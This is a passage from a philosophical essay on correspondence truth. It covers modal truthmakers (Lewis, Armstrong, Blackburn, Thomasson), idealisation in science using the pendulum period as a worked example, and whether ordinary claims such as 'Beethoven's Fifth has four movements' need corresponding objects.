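If "it could have rained" corresponds to something, it is therefore a counterexample to the contingency thesis. Lewis's principle doesn't help us find what it corresponds to, because a necessary truth is true in every world and so satisfies the principle automatically. Bricker (2013), in *Truthmaking*, reports that Lewis largely avoided the problem by considering truthmakers only for contingent truths.

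Armstrong did not accept S5 here. In 1989 he argued that possibilities are rearrangements of the properties and relations that things actually have, and that these properties and relations make it true that it could have rained. But some of them might never have belonged to anything, and then, on Armstrong's view, they would not have existed. There would have been fewer possibilities, and rain might not have been one of them. This requires a weaker logic, S4, which allows our world to have possibilities that some other worlds lack. As Lewis observed, Armstrong's view implies that what is actual might have been impossible. It also implies that there couldn't have been any fundamental properties besides the ones there are, which is hard to believe.

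### Rain in other worlds

According to modal realism, rain falls on a counterpart of Athens in another universe, which gives "it could have rained" something concrete to correspond to. The simple sentence "it is raining there" corresponds directly to that rain.

Hubert Humphrey lost the American presidential election of 1968, but he could have won. On Lewis's account, this is true because a counterpart of Humphrey, someone similar to him, wins in another world. Kripke objected that this changes the subject. He thought that Humphrey would care whether he himself could have won, but couldn't care less whether someone else, however similar to him, had won in another world. Lewis replied that it is Humphrey himself who could have won, because being someone who could have won is the same thing as having a winning counterpart. He added that abstract worlds are no better, since a set of propositions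 isn't Humphrey either.

The reply answers the charge that Lewis isn't talking about Humphrey, but it doesn't fully answer the worry about relevance. Rain in a universe with no connection to ours seems to have nothing to do with whether it could have rained in Athens yesterday. If we learned that there were no other universes, we would conclude that Lewis was wrong about possibility, not that Athens had to be dry yesterday.

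Believers in abstract worlds can explain why it's true that it could have rained by saying that some consistent story includes rain. Lewis objected that this account takes possibility for granted, because a consistent story is one that could be true, and "could" is what we were trying to explain. He also asked how a story represents things it doesn't mention. A story might give the position of every particle without ever using the word "rain". It would include rain only in the sense that, *necessarily*, if the story is true then it rains.

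This is a serious objection to defining possibility in other terms, but a correspondence theorist doesn't have to do that. "It could have rained" might correspond to there being a story that could be true, even if nobody can explain "could" any further. The relevance worry remains, because the sentence seems to be about Athens and its weather rather than about a set of propositions.

### Truthmakers close to home

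Armstrong later looked for truthmakers for possibilities among the ordinary facts. He relied on the principle that whatever makes a contingent truth true also makes it true that its negation is possible. Applied to the weather, the reasoning is:

1. Something, T, makes it true that it didn't rain.
2. It is contingent that it didn't rain.
3. Whatever makes a contingent truth true also makes it true that it is contingent.
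4. If it is contingent that it didn't rain, then it could have rained.
5. So T makes it true that it could have rained.

For Armstrong, T would be the totality fact, or part of it. So he needs only that one thing, and no other worlds, to account for both the absence of rain and its possibility.

Kalhat (2008), in *A Critique of Armstrong's Truthmaking Account of Possibility*, argues that the account presupposes modality. It does so in the second step, because calling the dry weather contingent already means that it could have rained. We may be able to use the argument to identify what makes that true, but we can't use it to explain what possibility is.

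The third step is also doubtful. In S5, whatever is contingent is necessarily contingent, so T's existence guarantees that the dry weather was contingent. But the existence of anything else, such as the leftovers in your refrigerator, guarantees it too. Pawl, in *The Possibility Principle and the Truthmakers for Modal Truths*, argues that Armstrong's reasoning makes every contingent thing a truthmaker for every modal truth. Armstrong wanted truthmakers to be relevant, so he has to explain why a fact about dry weather is relevant to the possibility of rain when the leftovers are not.

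### Blackburn's dilemma

In the 1980s Simon Blackburn raised a more general problem for attempts to say what makes something necessary. Suppose we explain why p is necessary by citing F. If F is itself necessary, we have explained one necessity with another, which is still unexplained. If F is contingent, then F might not have been so, and it looks as if p might not have been necessary.

The argument about contingent explanations needs an extra premise:

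1. F might not have been so: ◇¬F.
2. Necessarily, without F, p would not have been necessary: □(¬F → ¬□p).
3. So p might not have been necessary: ◇¬□p.

In S4 and S5, whatever is necessary is necessarily necessary, so the conclusion contradicts the assumption that p is necessary. But the second premise isn't always true, because without F, something else might have made the same claim true. If Armstrong is right, a contingent fact about yesterday's dry weather makes it true that it could have rained. If it had rained, that fact wouldn't have existed, but the rain would have made it true that rain was possible.

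This shows how a necessary truth could have a contingent truthmaker at every world. But the explanation doesn't quite escape the dilemma, because it relies on the necessary truth that at every world it either rains or doesn't.

It is less clear why we should object to explaining one necessity with another. Euler did this for the bridges of Königsberg, and people understood the matter better afterwards. Blackburn could reply that this leaves necessity in general unexplained. It may, but a truth can correspond to something that has no further explanation. The dilemma is a problem for people who want to reduce necessity to something else, but others also think that claims about necessity correspond to reality.

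### Rules in place of facts

Blackburn himself concluded that we should stop looking for a part of reality that such claims describe and ask what people do when they make them. Amie Thomasson develops an answer of this kind, called modal normativism, in *Norms and Necessity* (2020). In her view, a person who says "necessarily, all bachelors are unmarried" is conveying a rule for using words, much as a chess teacher conveys a rule by saying "bishops must move diagonally." The rule is that we may not call someone a bachelor if we call him married, and the speaker is not describing a special feature of bachelors. On this view, "it could have rained" conveys that the rules for our words permit us to describe yesterday as rainy.

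Thomasson still considers these claims true, but she doesn't think they need truthmakers. She also doesn't think they are *about* rules, so her view doesn't imply that bachelors could have been married if English had developed differently. As with Sidelle's conventionalism, "water is H2O" could still describe the world.

One objection is that people also use modal sentences without conveying any rule or permission. Someone who says "if it could have rained, the organisers should have hired a tent" hasn't said whether it could have rained. Thomasson answers that we have modal words in order to convey rules, but not every use has to convey one. We can learn which inferences modal words allow, and those inferences carry over to "if" sentences.

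A deeper difficulty is that some necessary truths aren't stated by any rule. The cubes of two positive whole numbers can never add up to the cube of a third, but nobody adopted a rule against saying that they do. Thomasson can say that this truth follows from rules we adopted for words like "plus" and "number". But one claim normally follows from another only if it is impossible for the second to be true and the first false. If that impossibility is also just a matter of rules, we need to know what follows from *those* rules, and the same question arises again. It also arises for the claim that it could have rained yesterday, because the rules permit us to describe yesterday as rainy only if no contradiction follows from the rules and that description together.

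## "A pendulum's period does not depend on its swing": idealised science

Physics students learn that a pendulum's period, the time it takes to swing across and back, does not depend on how far it swings. Physicists know this is only nearly true, but that is partly why pendulum clocks keep good time. Many scientific claims are also inexact, because scientists often leave out or simplify details to make a problem manageable. Philosophers call this idealisation. It seems to strengthen the argument that only necessary truths are exact enough to correspond to reality, since perhaps the only exactly true claims in science are mathematical ones.

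### The calculation

An ideal pendulum is a point-sized bob on a weightless rigid rod, swinging without air resistance. Let θ be the rod's angle from the vertical, L its length and g the acceleration due to gravity. The motion then obeys this equation:

d²θ/dt² = −(g/L) sin θ

Gravity pulls the bob back towards the middle, and the strength of the pull depends on the sine of the angle. Textbooks usually replace sin θ with θ, because the two are nearly equal for small angles measured in radians. If someone releases the bob from rest at an angle θ₀, the simplified equation has this solution:

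θ = θ₀ cos(√(g/L) t)

A cosine repeats every 2π, so the bob returns to its starting point after a time

T₀ = 2π√(L/g)

The angle θ₀ does not appear in this formula, so textbooks state that the period does not depend on the swing. For a one-metre pendulum, with g = 9.81 m/s², the formula gives 2.006 seconds.

At 20 degrees, θ is 0.349 and its sine is 0.342, so the replacement makes little difference. At 60 degrees, θ is 1.047 and its sine is only 0.866. Gravity then pulls the bob back less strongly than in the simplified equation, and the swing takes longer. Lima and Arun, in *An accurate formula for the period of a simple pendulum*, give the period without the simplification:

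T = 4√(L/g) ∫ dφ / √(1 − k² sin² φ), with φ running from 0 to π/2 and k = sin(θ₀/2)

Nobody can write this integral in terms of elementary functions, but a computer can evaluate it as precisely as anyone needs. For the one-metre pendulum it gives these periods:

| Largest angle from the vertical | Textbook formula | Exact equation |
|---|---|---|
| 5° | 2.006 s | 2.007 s |
| 20° | 2.006 s | 2.021 s |
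| 60° | 2.006 s | 2.153 s |
| 90° | 2.006 s | 2.368 s |

To test the exact equation, Lima and Arun hung a 400-gram lead cylinder on a metre and a half of sewing thread and timed its swings with a laser beam that the cylinder interrupted as it passed. Their measurements stayed close to the exact equation for swings of up to 90 degrees. According to *The AGM Simple Pendulum* (2012), a grandfather clock whose pendulum swings only five degrees to each side would still lose between four and eight minutes a week if its owner set the pendulum's length by the textbook formula.

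The "exact" equation is exact only for an ideal pendulum. A real bob has size, a real thread has weight, and air slows the swing.

### From pendulums to the necessity thesis

A defender of the necessity thesis could now argue as follows:

1. "A pendulum's period does not depend on its swing" is false of real pendulums, so it does not correspond to reality.
2. There is a similar claim that is exactly true: anything that obeys the simplified equation has the period 2π√(L/g), however far it swings.
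3. This claim is a theorem, so it is necessary.
4. The rest of science is similar. Claims about real things are only roughly true, and the claims that are exactly true are theorems.
5. Only exact truths correspond to reality.
6. So the only scientific claims that correspond to reality are necessary.

Many examples support the fourth premise. Ladyman mentions Johannes Kepler's law that the planets move in ellipses. Isaac Newton's theory of gravity explains why the orbits are nearly elliptical, but implies that they can't be exact ellipses, because the planets pull on the Sun and on one another.

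Albert Einstein made a famous remark that seems to fit this argument. In *Geometry and Experience* (1921), he wrote that the propositions of mathematics are not certain as far as they refer to reality, and "as far as they are certain, they do not refer to reality." But this supports the opposite conclusion about theorems. Einstein thought that in pure geometry the words "point" and "straight line" have no content beyond the axioms. To learn anything about real objects, we have to add a claim that experience could refute, such as that solid bodies fit together in the way Euclid's geometry describes. (He was talking about certainty rather than necessity, and "water is H2O" shows that a truth can be necessary without being certain in his sense.)

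The theorem about pendulums illustrates his point. It would be true even if nothing obeyed the simplified equation, because a universal claim is true when it has no exceptions. No pendulum that swings in a circular arc obeys the equation exactly. So if the theorem corresponds to anything, it probably corresponds to mathematical functions, and the argument then depends on whether these exist. If they don't, the argument shows at most that no scientific claim corresponds to reality.

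The fourth premise is also false. If a real one-metre pendulum, with a small lead bob on a light thread, swings 20 degrees to each side, the sentence "this pendulum takes between 2.00 and 2.03 seconds to swing across and back" is exactly true, although it isn't very precise. The ideal period is 2.021 seconds, which is 0.009 seconds from the nearer limit, and the air and the weight of the thread change it by much less than that. The sentence is also contingent, because the same pendulum would take about five seconds on the Moon, where gravity is about a sixth as strong.

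Even if the only real property here is the pendulum's more precise period, "takes between 2.00 and 2.03 seconds" is true because the pendulum has one of the precise periods in that range, just as "p or q" can be true because p is. Scientists can make many of their claims exactly true by stating a margin of error. Einstein gave a similar answer to the complaint that no real body is perfectly rigid. Physicists can specify the condition of a measuring rod well enough for it to stand in for a rigid one, and he took statements about rigid bodies to be about such rods.

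### Inexact descriptions and fictional systems

We can read the sentence "this pendulum's period is 2.006 seconds" as an approximation or as a description of an idealisation. In *Approximation and Idealization*, Norton (2012) defines an approximation as an inexact description of the real system, and an idealisation as another system, perhaps a fictional one, whose properties are similar to those of the real system. His example is a body falling through thin air. At first its speed is close to gt, so "its speed is gt" is an approximation. An imagined body falling in a vacuum, whose speed is exactly gt, is an idealisation.

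This matters to correspondence because an approximation describes the real system slightly falsely, whereas a description of an idealisation can be exactly true but is about a different system. Norton also shows that there isn't always a suitable system for an approximation to describe exactly. As a sphere grows, the ratio of its surface area to its volume approaches zero, but there is no infinitely large sphere for which the ratio is zero, because every point in space is a finite distance from the centre.

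The pendulum seems to be another case of this kind. As the swing gets smaller, the period of a one-metre pendulum approaches 2.006 seconds, but a pendulum with no swing has no period. There is also no smallest swing, so the textbook formula can't be an exact description of an ideal pendulum with the smallest possible swing. It is better to treat the formula as an inexact description of real pendulums.

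### Laws that misdescribe

A margin of error is enough for a claim about one pendulum, but it may not be enough for the laws that explain why pendulums swing. Nancy Cartwright (1983), in *Do the Laws of Physics State the Facts?*, argues that the fundamental laws of physics are false if we take them to describe what objects do. Newton's law of gravitation gives the force between two bodies as

F = Gmm′/r²

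where m and m′ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. But if the bodies also have electric charge, the force between them is different. Between an electron and a proton the electrical force is so much stronger that the law isn't even approximately right.

The law becomes true if we add "when no other forces are acting". Cartwright objects that it then no longer helps to explain what happens when other forces *are* acting, as they nearly always are. In her view, physicists therefore have to give up truth to gain explanatory power.

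A natural reply is that two forces act between charged bodies, each obeying its own law, and add up to the total. Cartwright thinks that only the total force is real and that adding forces is something we do in calculations. Lewis Creary argued that the separate forces are real and the total isn't. Cartwright accepts that he may be right about forces but doubts that his approach works in general. Her example is the carbon atom, whose lowest state has five energy levels. With only the electrical forces, there would be three. An interaction that involves the electrons' spin splits the lowest of these into three, which makes five in total. The level that splits isn't one of the five, or part of any of them, so it is hard to see how the electrical forces could have produced it.

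Cartwright admits that physicists can also derive all five levels from more general laws, but she thinks this derivation alone would leave out how the separate causes combine. Her objection is about explanation, and a law can correspond to reality without explaining much. Hoefer replies that physics gives strong evidence for universal fundamental laws.

Cartwright's argument doesn't support the necessity thesis. If "when no other forces are acting, gravity weakens with the square of the distance" is true, it isn't a theorem, since gravity could presumably have weakened with the cube. She also thinks that many claims in biology and engineering state facts, as do everyday claims about things like cookies burning in the oven. Most of these claims are contingent.

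### Empirical adequacy and useful falsehoods

Bas van Fraassen's constructive empiricism is more cautious about science but less radical about truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* describes it as a view about the aim of science. Scientific realists say that science aims at literally true theories, while van Fraassen says that it aims only at empirically adequate ones, which roughly means theories that are right about everything observable. A scientist can therefore accept a theory about electrons without believing that electrons exist.

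He uses "observable" to mean observable without instruments, and in *Constructive Empiricism Now* (2001) he argues that even light is not observable. He describes an apparatus in which a lamp shines into a box without lighting the walls. Anyone who looks in sees only darkness until a lever moves an object into the beam. They then see the object, but not the light itself.

Van Fraassen still thinks theories are literally true or false. If there are electrons, the claim that there are electrons is true, whether or not science aims to establish it. His view therefore concerns what we need to believe, not which truths correspond to reality. It also gives no reason to doubt the claim about the pendulum's period, because people can see a pendulum swing.

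Idealisation is a problem even for van Fraassen's more modest aim of empirical adequacy. Measurements with a good enough timer show that the textbook formula isn't empirically adequate, yet physicists still use it. He could say that physicists accept mechanics as a whole, which also implies that the formula is slightly wrong. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Richard Healey's objection that scientists can accept a theory without believing that it is empirically adequate.

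Catherine Elgin goes further in *True Enough* (2017). She calls successful idealisations "felicitous falsehoods" and argues that they are part of our understanding of the world, not just temporary substitutes for something more accurate. A simplified model can draw attention to a feature it shares with real things. The textbook pendulum, for example, makes it easy to see that the period depends on length and gravity but not on the weight of the bob.

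This explains well why physicists keep the formula when they have a better one, but it doesn't show that truth is unimportant. The formula is useful because sin θ is close to θ when the angle is small, and because real pendulums obey something close to the exact equation. Someone who knew neither fact wouldn't know when to stop using the formula.

### Approximate truth and preserved structure

Realists usually claim only that our best theories are approximately true. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism and Antirealism*, they often add that the success of these theories would otherwise be a miracle. A correspondence theorist then has to explain how a false sentence can nearly correspond to reality.

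Margins of error may explain approximate truth. "The period is 2.006 seconds" is approximately true of the pendulum that swings 20 degrees because it is exactly true that the period is within 1% of 2.006 seconds. This explanation does not require a special relation of near-correspondence. It is harder to apply to a theory that is wrong about what exists, since "burning wood releases phlogiston" has no obvious margin of error.

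How accurate the formula needs to be depends on the purpose. *Finding the period of a simple pendulum* (2018) gives the example of a pendulum that swings 45 degrees to each side. The textbook formula is only a few per cent out, but after about 13 swings the predicted pendulum is half a period ahead of the real one. The error may not matter to someone timing a single swing. This resembles what Barnard and Horgan call mediated correspondence, because the standards of the context help to determine whether it is right to assert the sentence. But those standards don't affect how long the pendulum takes, and context-dependence is not arbitrariness, as Luo and Chua (2026) put it in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*.

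Luo and Chua discuss how physicists check idealisations. Ernan McMullin argued in 1985 that they can do it by gradually adding back what they left out. The ideal gas law, for example, is PV = nRT, where P is the pressure, V the volume, n the amount of gas, T the temperature and R a constant. It ignores the size of the molecules and the forces between them. Johannes van der Waals added a term for each:

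(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT

Here a represents the attraction between the molecules and b their size. Setting both to zero gives the ideal gas law, and the equation also shows that that law works best at low pressure and high temperature. Van der Waals's equation is itself only an approximation. Critics have objected that this kind of checking could never end, because nobody has a complete description of the world to compare a model with. Luo and Chua reply that comparison with a *more* realistic model is enough for some justification.

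Some idealisations are harder to undo. *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* quotes Michael Strevens's view that idealisations distort only details that make no difference to what we are trying to explain. Collin Rice replies in *Models Don't Decompose That Way* that many of the best models can't be divided into accurate and distorted parts. The pendulum is an easy case for Strevens, since the two equations differ only in that one has θ where the other has sin θ. Black holes are a harder case. The early models were perfectly symmetrical, and many physicists suspected that the symmetry produced the singularities, where the theory breaks down. Nobody could simply remove the symmetry and solve the equations again. But in the 1960s Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking proved, by a different method, that singularities occur under much more general conditions. So physicists can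 sometimes check a model's conclusion even when they can't correct its assumptions one by one.

Another realist reply, which John Worrall defended in 1989, is that science gets the structure of the world right even when it is wrong about what has that structure. Augustin Fresnel had worked out how much light glass reflects by treating light as a vibration in an ether, a substance that was supposed to fill all space. There is no ether, but James Clerk Maxwell's later theory of electromagnetism kept Fresnel's equations. Worrall's view helps with the objection that many successful past theories turned out to be false, so current ones probably will too.

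The reply suits philosophers who think that correspondence is shared structure. But equations often survive only as approximations. The formula for the pendulum's period can be written as a series:

T = T₀(1 + θ₀²/16 + …)

The textbook formula keeps only the first term. A realist who relies on preserved structure therefore still needs an account of approximate truth.

### Truth within a practice

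Marques argues in *Practice-Constituted Realism* that realists and their opponents both wrongly assume a theory is a set of claims that are already true or false. They then disagree about whether the theory's success is evidence that those claims are true. Marques thinks a theory on its own is only a formal structure, which becomes true or false when scientists use it. To use it, they have to supply missing information, such as the length of the pendulum, and decide which approximations to allow.

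This is plausible for an equation on a blackboard, which doesn't specify any particular pendulum. It is also compatible with correspondence, because even if a physicist's practice determines that the equation expresses the claim that this pendulum has a period between 2.00 and 2.03 seconds, the pendulum still determines whether that claim is true. Marques agrees that scientific practices succeed because the world constrains them.

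He also draws the stronger conclusion that we can't simply say eighteenth-century chemists were wrong about phlogiston, because their claims got their content from practices that no longer exist. This is less convincing. We may need to study those practices to find out what the chemists meant, but once we understand the claim that burning wood releases phlogiston, we can deny it.

### Correspondence in quantum mechanics

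Classical mechanics gives a pendulum a definite position and speed at every moment, whether or not anyone measures them. Karakostas (2015), in *Correspondence Truth and Quantum Mechanics*, argues that this is why the ordinary correspondence theory suits classical physics, and that quantum physics needs a different version. On the standard interpretation, if an electron's spin is definitely up along one axis, the claim that its spin is up along a perpendicular axis is neither true nor false.

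In 1967, Simon Kochen and Ernst Specker proved a theorem showing that the problem isn't just ignorance of the hidden values. For certain particles, we can measure whether the spin along any given direction is zero. Quantum mechanics implies that for any three directions at right angles to one another, the answer is "yes" for exactly one. Each direction belongs to many such trios. Kochen and Specker found a set of 117 directions for which we can't give each direction a single answer without breaking the rule for some trio. So if there are answers at all, at least some must depend on which other directions we measure at the same time.

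Karakostas therefore adds the experimental context to the definition of truth. A proposition is true in a context if it expresses a state of affairs in that context and the state of affairs obtains. He considers this a realist view. Choosing what to measure determines which propositions have a truth value, but it doesn't determine whether they are true or false, and being true isn't the same as being verified. Ordinary correspondence is the special case where we can safely leave the context out.

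His proposal depends on how we interpret quantum mechanics. In David Bohm's version, particles always have definite positions, so a claim about where a particle is can correspond to reality in the ordinary way. Even for spin, we may be able to keep direct correspondence by treating "its spin is up" as describing a relation between the particle and the apparatus, since the three conditions allow relations as well as properties. On either approach, a true report that the spin is up is usually contingent, because the same measurement could have found it down.

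## "Beethoven's Fifth has four movements": ordinary claims and their objects

"Beethoven's Fifth has four movements" has the same grammar as "Theaetetus is sitting", a name followed by a predicate. If the sentence corresponds directly to reality, then reality must include something that the name refers to and that has four movements, the large sections of a symphony. Physicists can point to a pendulum they are describing, but it is harder to say what anyone could point to as the symphony.

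### What the name could pick out

Beethoven's Fifth isn't his manuscript, since the symphony would survive if the manuscript burned. It isn't a single performance either, since the symphony would still have four movements if a fire alarm stopped an orchestra after two. It also isn't all the performances taken together, because they contain many thousands of movements.

Many philosophers think the symphony is an abstract pattern of sounds that orchestras follow when they play it. Julian Dodd holds that such patterns have always existed and that Beethoven therefore discovered the Fifth. Jerrold Levinson argued in 1980 that composers create their works. He proposed that a work is a pattern as specified by a particular composer at a particular time, so the Fifth began to exist when Beethoven composed it. Guy Rohrbaugh suggested in 2003 that a work is more like a historical individual, which depends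 on things like scores and performances and could have turned out differently.

The choice between these views affects whether the sentence is contingent. A pattern couldn't have had more parts than it has, just as the series 1, 2, 3, 4 couldn't have had five members. If "Beethoven's Fifth" names a pattern, the sentence is necessarily true, and Beethoven would have written a different symphony if he had added a movement. On Rohrbaugh's view, he could have given this same symphony a fifth movement. But perhaps "Beethoven's Fifth" is short for "the fifth symphony that Beethoven completed". In that case, the sentence is contingent whichever view is right, because the description could have fitted a different work, just as "the number of planets" could have picked out nine instead of eight.

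Concertgoers know that the Fifth has four movements without having a view about any of this. That doesn't prove that the sentence's truth doesn't depend on the answer, since people knew there was water in the rivers before they knew what water was. But chemists eventually found out, and nobody knows what investigation could decide between Dodd and Levinson. Terence Horgan's explanation is that the sentence can be true without an object called "Beethoven's Fifth" to make it true.

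### A universe with one thing in it

In *Austere Realism*, Horgan and Potrč apply this idea to nearly everything people talk about. They think the correct list of what exists leaves out mountains and tables as well as symphonies, and they give two main arguments for this.

The first concerns when several things make up a further thing. A top and four legs seem to make up a table, but your nose and the Eiffel Tower don't seem to make up anything. Being fastened together doesn't explain the difference, because two people in handcuffs don't make up a third object, while the Sun and planets seem to make up a solar system though nothing fastens them together. Horgan and Potrč think the correct answer must be general and systematic. No such answer fits most of our ordinary judgments, so they conclude that many of those judgments are wrong.

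The weak point is the demand for a general answer. Something might explain, in each case, why the parts do or don't make up a whole, even if there is no neat rule. Horgan and Potrč take a similar view of truth. They think the standards for correct statements follow no exceptionless rules, but they don't regard a statement's correctness as inexplicable.

Their other argument is about vagueness. Suppose someone walks from the summit of Mont Blanc to the sea. She starts on the mountain and ends off it, though no single step seems to take her off it. If the mountain had no exact edge, any two neighbouring places on her route would have the same status. But then the sea would have the same status as the summit. Horgan and Potrč conclude that there are no vague objects, and therefore no mountains.

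A common reply is that only our words are vague. There are many precise lumps of rock, and nobody has decided which of them "Mont Blanc" names. Horgan and Potrč answer that it is also vague which lumps are acceptable candidates for the name. They are right, but someone who believes that mountains exist can reply that "acceptable candidate" is another vague phrase.

Horgan and Potrč conclude that only one concrete thing exists, the entire cosmos, which they call "the blobject". It has no parts, although it varies enormously from place to place. As a rough analogy, "There is a bump in the carpet" is true because of the carpet's shape, and we don't have to count the bump as a thing in addition to the carpet.

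A less drastic view is that ordinary objects exist but are not among the fundamental constituents of reality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ordinary Objects* mentions several philosophers who hold it. On this view, the Moon exists, and "The Moon orbits the Earth" could still correspond directly, because the three conditions don't require objects to be fundamental.

### Correct by the standards of a context

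Horgan and Potrč want to allow that geographers and musicologists can make true statements. In their view, a statement is true when it is semantically correct, meaning correct to affirm given how the world is and the standards that govern statements in that context. A statement that everyone in a context accepts can still be incorrect, since they may all misapply its standards or be ignorant of the relevant facts.

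For symphonies, the standards tell us roughly to count the sections that the composer set out as movements. Beethoven set out four. As Ulatowski explains, the sentence is true on this account because of its connections with a wide range of human activities, such as composing, printing scores and giving concerts. The standards matter, because the third movement of the Fifth runs into the fourth without a break, and a listener who counted by silences would get three. But they don't license just any number. (Ulatowski's own version of the example gives the symphony twenty-four movements, which is too many by any ordinary standard.)

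The philosopher Michael Lynch, in a summary quoted by Ulatowski, describes a spectrum of stricter and looser standards for truth. Standards at one end require direct correspondence to objects and properties that exist independently of minds. At the other end, the standards settle almost by themselves whether a statement is true. Most everyday statements, including those about corporations and works of art, fall in between. Horgan and Potrč think much of science does too.

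The standards for a single sentence can also change with context. Khoo (2015), in a review of *Austere Realism*, illustrates the purpose of the theory with "There are mountains in North America" and "There are no mountains". These look inconsistent, but Horgan and Potrč accept both. A geologist can truly affirm the first under ordinary standards, and the second is true under the strictest possible standards, which apply in a discussion of what ultimately exists.

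One can accept this account of truth without believing in the blobject. Barnard and Horgan separate the question of what truth is from the question of what exists, and call their position on truth metaphysically neutral. A Platonist could agree with them about truth and still think that "Beethoven's Fifth" names a pattern.

### Three objects or seven

Hilary Putnam thought that even a complete knowledge of a tiny world wouldn't tell us how many objects it contains. Marvan (2016), in *Conceptual Relativity Meets Realism in Metaphysics*, sets out his example. Imagine a world with just three individuals, x1, x2 and x3. Most people would say that it contains three objects. But some logicians hold that any two things have a sum, which is a further object with both of them as parts. By their count there are seven:

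x1, x2, x3, x1 + x2, x1 + x3, x2 + x3, x1 + x2 + x3

In general, n individuals give 2ⁿ − 1 objects. Each individual is either in a combination or out of it, which makes 2ⁿ combinations, and we subtract the empty one.

Putnam held that neither count is right until we choose a way of counting. There is a method for converting one description into the other, though the two seem to conflict. If x1 is red and x2 is black, the logician says that there is an object that is partly red and partly black. Someone who doesn't believe in sums can express the same state of affairs by saying that there is a red object and a black one.

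In his later work, Putnam accepted that the world is independent of our minds but denied that it has only one correct and complete description. This is a problem for direct correspondence, which requires each name to pick out something in the one correct ontology. Horgan and Potrč disagree with Putnam and think there is exactly one correct ontology. By their strictest standards, the actual world contains only one concrete object.

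Peter van Inwagen finds it incredible that a convention could settle whether sums exist. According to Marvan, he compares this to decreeing a golden mountain into existence. Putnam could say that the convention governs how we use the word "object" and creates nothing. But if the word means different things to the two speakers, they aren't disagreeing, and the example seems to lose its interest. Putnam denied that the meaning changes. "There is too much coffee on the table" can be about full mugs, a spill or bags of beans, but he thought that "coffee" keeps its core meaning in each case and that "object" is flexible in the same way.

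Sums are also odd objects. If the body of a lamp, with its bulb, already counts as a lamp, then the sum of the body and its detachable shade seems to be a second lamp in the same place. So Marvan thinks physics provides better examples. In some models, physicists can convert a description of a system of fermions into an equivalent description of a system of bosons. This is surprising because bosons can share a quantum state and fermions can't. Both descriptions fit the same observations, and neither is simply the other with extra objects added.

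Even if Putnam was right, choosing a way of counting doesn't settle the answer. A world with four individuals contains four objects by one method and fifteen by the logician's, which never gives exactly eight for any world. Similarly, we can count a symphony's movements by the composer's divisions or by the silences, but either way the result depends on what Beethoven wrote.

### Can one thing be London?

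The linguist Noam Chomsky raised a different doubt, about names. Vecsey (2021), in *Chomsky's London*, explains that people use "London" for a location, the people who live there, the buildings, the institutions and even some of the air. They can do this in a single sentence. Chomsky's example describes London as so unhappy, ugly and polluted that someone should destroy it and rebuild it a hundred miles away, as the same city. The argument is roughly this:

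1. If "London" always refers to one thing in the world, that thing has all the properties that we truly ascribe to London.
2. Some of these belong to things in space, such as lying on the Thames, and others to abstract institutions, such as functioning as the centre of government.
3. Nothing is both a thing in space and an abstract institution.
4. So "London" doesn't always refer to one thing in the world.

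Christopher Kennedy and Jason Stanley replied that if there were no such thing as London, we should conclude that "London is a city in England" isn't true. Vecsey thinks this misreads Chomsky, who says London is not a fiction. Chomsky accepts that people use the name to talk about the world, but he denies that the name itself stands in a fixed relation to an object. He thinks a scientific theory of language should instead study what goes on in speakers' minds.

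Jeffrey King replies that "London" has several related meanings, including one for the location and another for the citizens. That works well when a sentence concerns only one of them. It is less clear what the name means in "London lies on the Thames and functions as the centre of government", where it occurs once but is the subject of both verbs. Beethoven's Fifth presents the same difficulty. Someone can say that it lasts about half an hour and has a coffee stain on page twelve, although the duration belongs to a performance and the stain to a score.

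The second premise is questionable, though. A person can weigh 70 kilograms and be the treasurer of a chess club, and nobody infers that the treasurer is an abstract object. Perhaps a city can likewise be a thing in space that has a political role. This answers the Thames example better than the rebuilding one, because a city made of particular buildings on a particular site couldn't survive losing all those buildings. Direct correspondence may still hold for "London lies on the Thames", but Chomsky's examples are good evidence that grammar alone doesn't show which object a sentence requires in order to be true.

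### Why not say that ordinary claims are false?

If there are no tables, one might think that people who say there are tables are mistaken. People used to say that the Sun travels round the Earth, and we say they were wrong, though their mistake was natural because of how the sky looks. We don't invent lenient standards to make them right.

Horgan and Potrč think it would be perverse to say that everyone is wrong when a theory is available on which ordinary statements are true. But they also have to explain why "there are no tables" still sounds false to philosophers who know that the strict standards apply. They say that we perceive tables as things that exist out there, so we fail to notice the change of standards. Their opponents could use this explanation equally well, because if the way tables look can lead philosophers to reject a truth, it can also lead everyone else to accept a falsehood.

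Horgan and Potrč's view also risks relativism. They say that "there are mountains" means the same under both sets of standards. If so, a geologist and a metaphysician who affirm it say the same thing, yet the geologist speaks truly and the metaphysician falsely. What the two say therefore seems to be true only relative to a context, although Horgan and Potrč reject the label "relativism". Nor can Horgan and Potrč treat the geologist like someone who looks into the fridge and says "there is no beer", because that person is ignoring beer that exists, while the geologist, on their view, is counting mountains that don't exist.

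Lynch raised a related objection in 2002. He saw advantages in Horgan's theory but found a deep tension between tolerating more than one kind of truth and believing in only one type of reality. If "there are symphonies" is literally true by musicians' standards, it isn't obvious why we should use only the metaphysician's standards to find out what there is. Horgan can answer that only the strict standards require a real item for each name, so they are the right ones for listing real items. That answer is reasonable if there is a single correct list, but Putnam meant his example to challenge that assumption.

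### One relation or several

Ulatowski objects that mediated correspondence isn't a single relation. He argues that if statements can be true in different ways, the theory is a form of pluralism, whatever its defenders call it.

Ulatowski imagines a father and his five-year-old son who both say that Santa Claus has a white beard. The son thinks he is describing a real man, so his standards seem to call for direct correspondence, and his statement fails to meet them. The father is going along with the story, so his statement is true in a mediated way. Ulatowski asks which standards govern the conversation, and says that Barnard and Horgan need to supply a principle for deciding. Without one, he thinks, they will have difficulty explaining why it is true that Krampus, a figure from Alpine folklore, is a malevolent demon but false that Santa is.

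The degree of mediation can decide whether a statement is true, so Barnard and Horgan are too quick to treat it as secondary. But the need for a principle doesn't establish pluralism. Drivers keep to the left in Britain and to the right in France, and it can be unclear which rules apply in a border zone or private car park. Driving legally is still one property, complying with whatever rules are in force. Ulatowski himself allows that different standards might track a single property of truth.

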